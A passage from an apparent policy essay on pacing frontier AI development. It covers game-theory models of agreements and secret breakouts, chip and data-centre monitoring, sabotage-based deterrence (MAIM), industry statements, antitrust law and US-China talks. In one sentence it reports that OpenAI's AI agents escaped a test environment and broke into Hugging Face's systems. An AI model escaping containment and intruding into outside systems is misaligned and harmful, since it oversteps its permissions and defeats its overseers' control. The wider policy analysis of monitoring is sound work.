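The greater the danger, the longer the delay that pacing can survive. In the example, if the risk is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If the risk is 0.6, the maximum falls to about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

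A firm can therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased work, as long as its rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators employee-level access, and called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. But an evaluator shortens the delay only if rivals learn what it finds, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence make it harder for rivals to check that Anthropic is pacing.

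### When a win would end the game

The threat of retaliation deters a side from breaking an agreement only if its rival would still be able to retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks away earns more but never defeats its rival, so the rival can still respond. A country with superintelligence, however, might disable its rival's data centres or weapons, and the rival's threat to race afterwards would then not deter it. Aschenbrenner worries about this danger from a secret breakout.

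In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 60% chance of another round each time, lasting restraint was worth 7.5 and pressing on was worth 7. But pressing on might also bring a decisive win, which would be worth 10 if it gave the winner 4 in every round. If the chance of such a win is above one in six, pressing on is the better choice and the agreement fails.

The objection is weaker if a lead takes a long time to become decisive, because the other side can then catch up as long as it discovers the breakout soon enough. Fear of a disaster may also discourage a breakout, since a country that wins the race could still lose control of its system.

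### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a country would have to respond. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower, which is six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

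Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up faster. The leader's visible advantage stays the same while its time to respond shrinks.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 1 from an open race. A country that secretly breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if it does. Each will keep the agreement if the other has at least a 32% chance of responding in time, since breaking out then yields no more than 2.5 on average. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to maintain that 32% chance. Neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5, because it would then be better off in an open race.

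| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff falls below 1 and both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. That date depends heavily on the assumptions.

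| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
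| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The agreement never starts |

These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides some of them. The model also leaves out the possibility of false alarms. Its treatment of a decisive win is especially debatable. Gan assumes that a leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But in the same calibration, a leader that kept waiting until the scheduled restart would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

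A cautious government might also want much more than a 32% chance of catching a breakout. Raising that chance to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring. In the example, that would cost 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay.

Whatever the exact dates, an agreement that freezes capability but lets computing power grow needs stricter monitoring every year. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows. The two countries could also limit the growth of computing power. In Gan's model, that would stop the time to respond from shrinking, but customers would have fewer chips.

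Extreme danger can make a breakout harder to deter. In Gan's scenario where racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing. Its rival knows this, so the threat to race doesn't work until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that greater danger helps pacing, because a firm that breaks away risks its own profits. In Gan's model, countries can win control by breaking out, so the prize may outweigh the danger.

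### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Under Plan A, both countries would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

Large sites are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Individual chips are much harder to track. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If monitors missed a number of chips near the top of that range, a country could use them to run a major training project in secret.

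Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that it matched the saved records. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 1% of a country's declared chips, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in that run. The method wouldn't detect training on undeclared chips.

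| Method | What it can reveal | How it can fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites escape notice | Analysts already use both |
| Chip registers | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggling, and older chips with no records | Export controls provide partial records |
| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared chips and connections | Hosts restrict access to protect secrets | Nuclear treaties offer experience, but AI sites differ |
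| Saved training records | Training that breaks the limits | Developers forge or omit records | Mostly research proposals |
| Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken rules | Pressure, redaction and limited access | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic |

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed six approaches to verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance by combining these approaches, but that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The hardware locks discussed earlier could strengthen inspections if they resisted tampering, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

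Even good inspections would become less effective as algorithms improved. If developers needed a third as much computing power each year for the same result, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. AI systems that do research also make it harder to distinguish using a model from improving it. A data centre running agents that design better algorithms may look much like one that answers customers' questions, so a limit on training alone would miss this research.

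Inspections can also endanger the country that allows them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who learns how a data centre works also learns how to attack it. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring takes, and so may understate the burden of an agreement.

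### Enforcing limits by sabotage

A country that discovers a breakout could try to destroy it instead of racing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalating to strikes on data centres. They argued that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to damage.

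This answers the objection about a decisive win, since sabotage would come before anyone had won. A heavier punishment also requires less monitoring. If sabotage left a country in Gan's example with 0 instead of 1, a 22% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Countries would not need to sign a treaty, though Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that they make clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

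The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals might not see the danger in time, or might see it where it didn't exist. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is breaking out, and that its rival's spies would raise the alarm for 90% of real breakouts and 5% of harmless projects. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real. A country that restarted its own research in response to a false alarm could stop again, but bombing a data centre might start a war.

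Deterrence doesn't require certainty, because a government may hold back even if it thinks an attack is only fairly likely. But a fairly likely attack also gives it a reason to hide its work, bury its data centres or spread them across many sites. These steps would make sabotage less effective and leave the other side with worse information.

Experience with nuclear programmes gives limited support to the proposal. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons through a larger, more secret programme. Neither attack persuaded the target to stop, though sabotage may have delayed Iran's programme, and a delay matters more in a fast AI race. A state with nuclear weapons could also respond to sabotage in ways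 that Iraq and Iran could not. Patell and Guest's fear that a rival might attack before it loses the chance applies here too.

### The companies' attempt to slow down together

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said the world currently lacks these tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

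The statement did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later. Asking only for that option made the statement easy to sign for anyone who wasn't ready to slow down, but it also directed effort toward the missing means of checking compliance, without which rivals can't keep a joint limit.

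A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

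Amodei's September essay went further than the statement. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work.

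Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). President Trump was less receptive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

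Public support of this kind is easy to give, but it can still be useful. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race mainly because they expect each other to race, so statements that change those expectations could be enough to prevent a race. Below the lower cutoff, firms would still prefer to race, whatever their leaders say.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that companies can be trusted to restrain themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slower race tends to protect whoever is in front, so the proposal suited Anthropic's interests even if Amodei's concern was sincere. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026)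 argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that the evaluator METR lacks. Evaluators could still tell rivals when to stop cooperating, but that helps only if the rivals already want to pace development.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits could make a later agreement on the pace of AI development easier to verify, but a company can pass an audit of its controls however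 fast it develops AI.

### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

Cartels keep prices high through the same reasoning that could sustain pacing. Each member holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. US antitrust law lets a company watch its rivals and decide for itself to slow down, but generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

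Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed to act together, not just that several executives voiced the same opinion.

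The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can share safety test results with little legal risk, but a joint promise to delay their next models looks much more like a restriction on supply.

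An antitrust waiver meant to protect the public from AI could also protect companies from competition. Firms that met to discuss delays might also discuss prices, or set safety standards too strict for small rivals. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about sharing information, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits over an agreed delay.

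The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. A similar agreement on AI could cover only the timing of dangerous work, exclude prices and customers, admit government observers and expire after a year.

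Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress have not made an agreement with each other. They can also lobby together for such a law. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement and rules for pacing the frontier. A law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement, though only within the country's jurisdiction.

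### The United States and China

The two governments are much further from an agreement than the companies are. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could use a hotline to explain that the attack was an accident before China retaliated. But a hotline wouldn't limit either country's AI or let either side verify what the other says. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first treaty limiting strategic weapons until 1972.

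Both governments also have reasons to doubt an offer to slow down. American officials fear giving up a lead to China, whose open-weight models are getting closer to the best American ones, according to Axios. China could reasonably suspect that a pause would preserve the American lead, particularly if export controls stayed in place.

Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating. Gan's model partly supports this, because slowing the follower gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. But a bigger American advantage could make China less willing to cooperate. In the baseline, each country expects half the control if the race resumes. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to break it. The last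 month in which the agreement could hold would then fall from 18.9 to 10.8.
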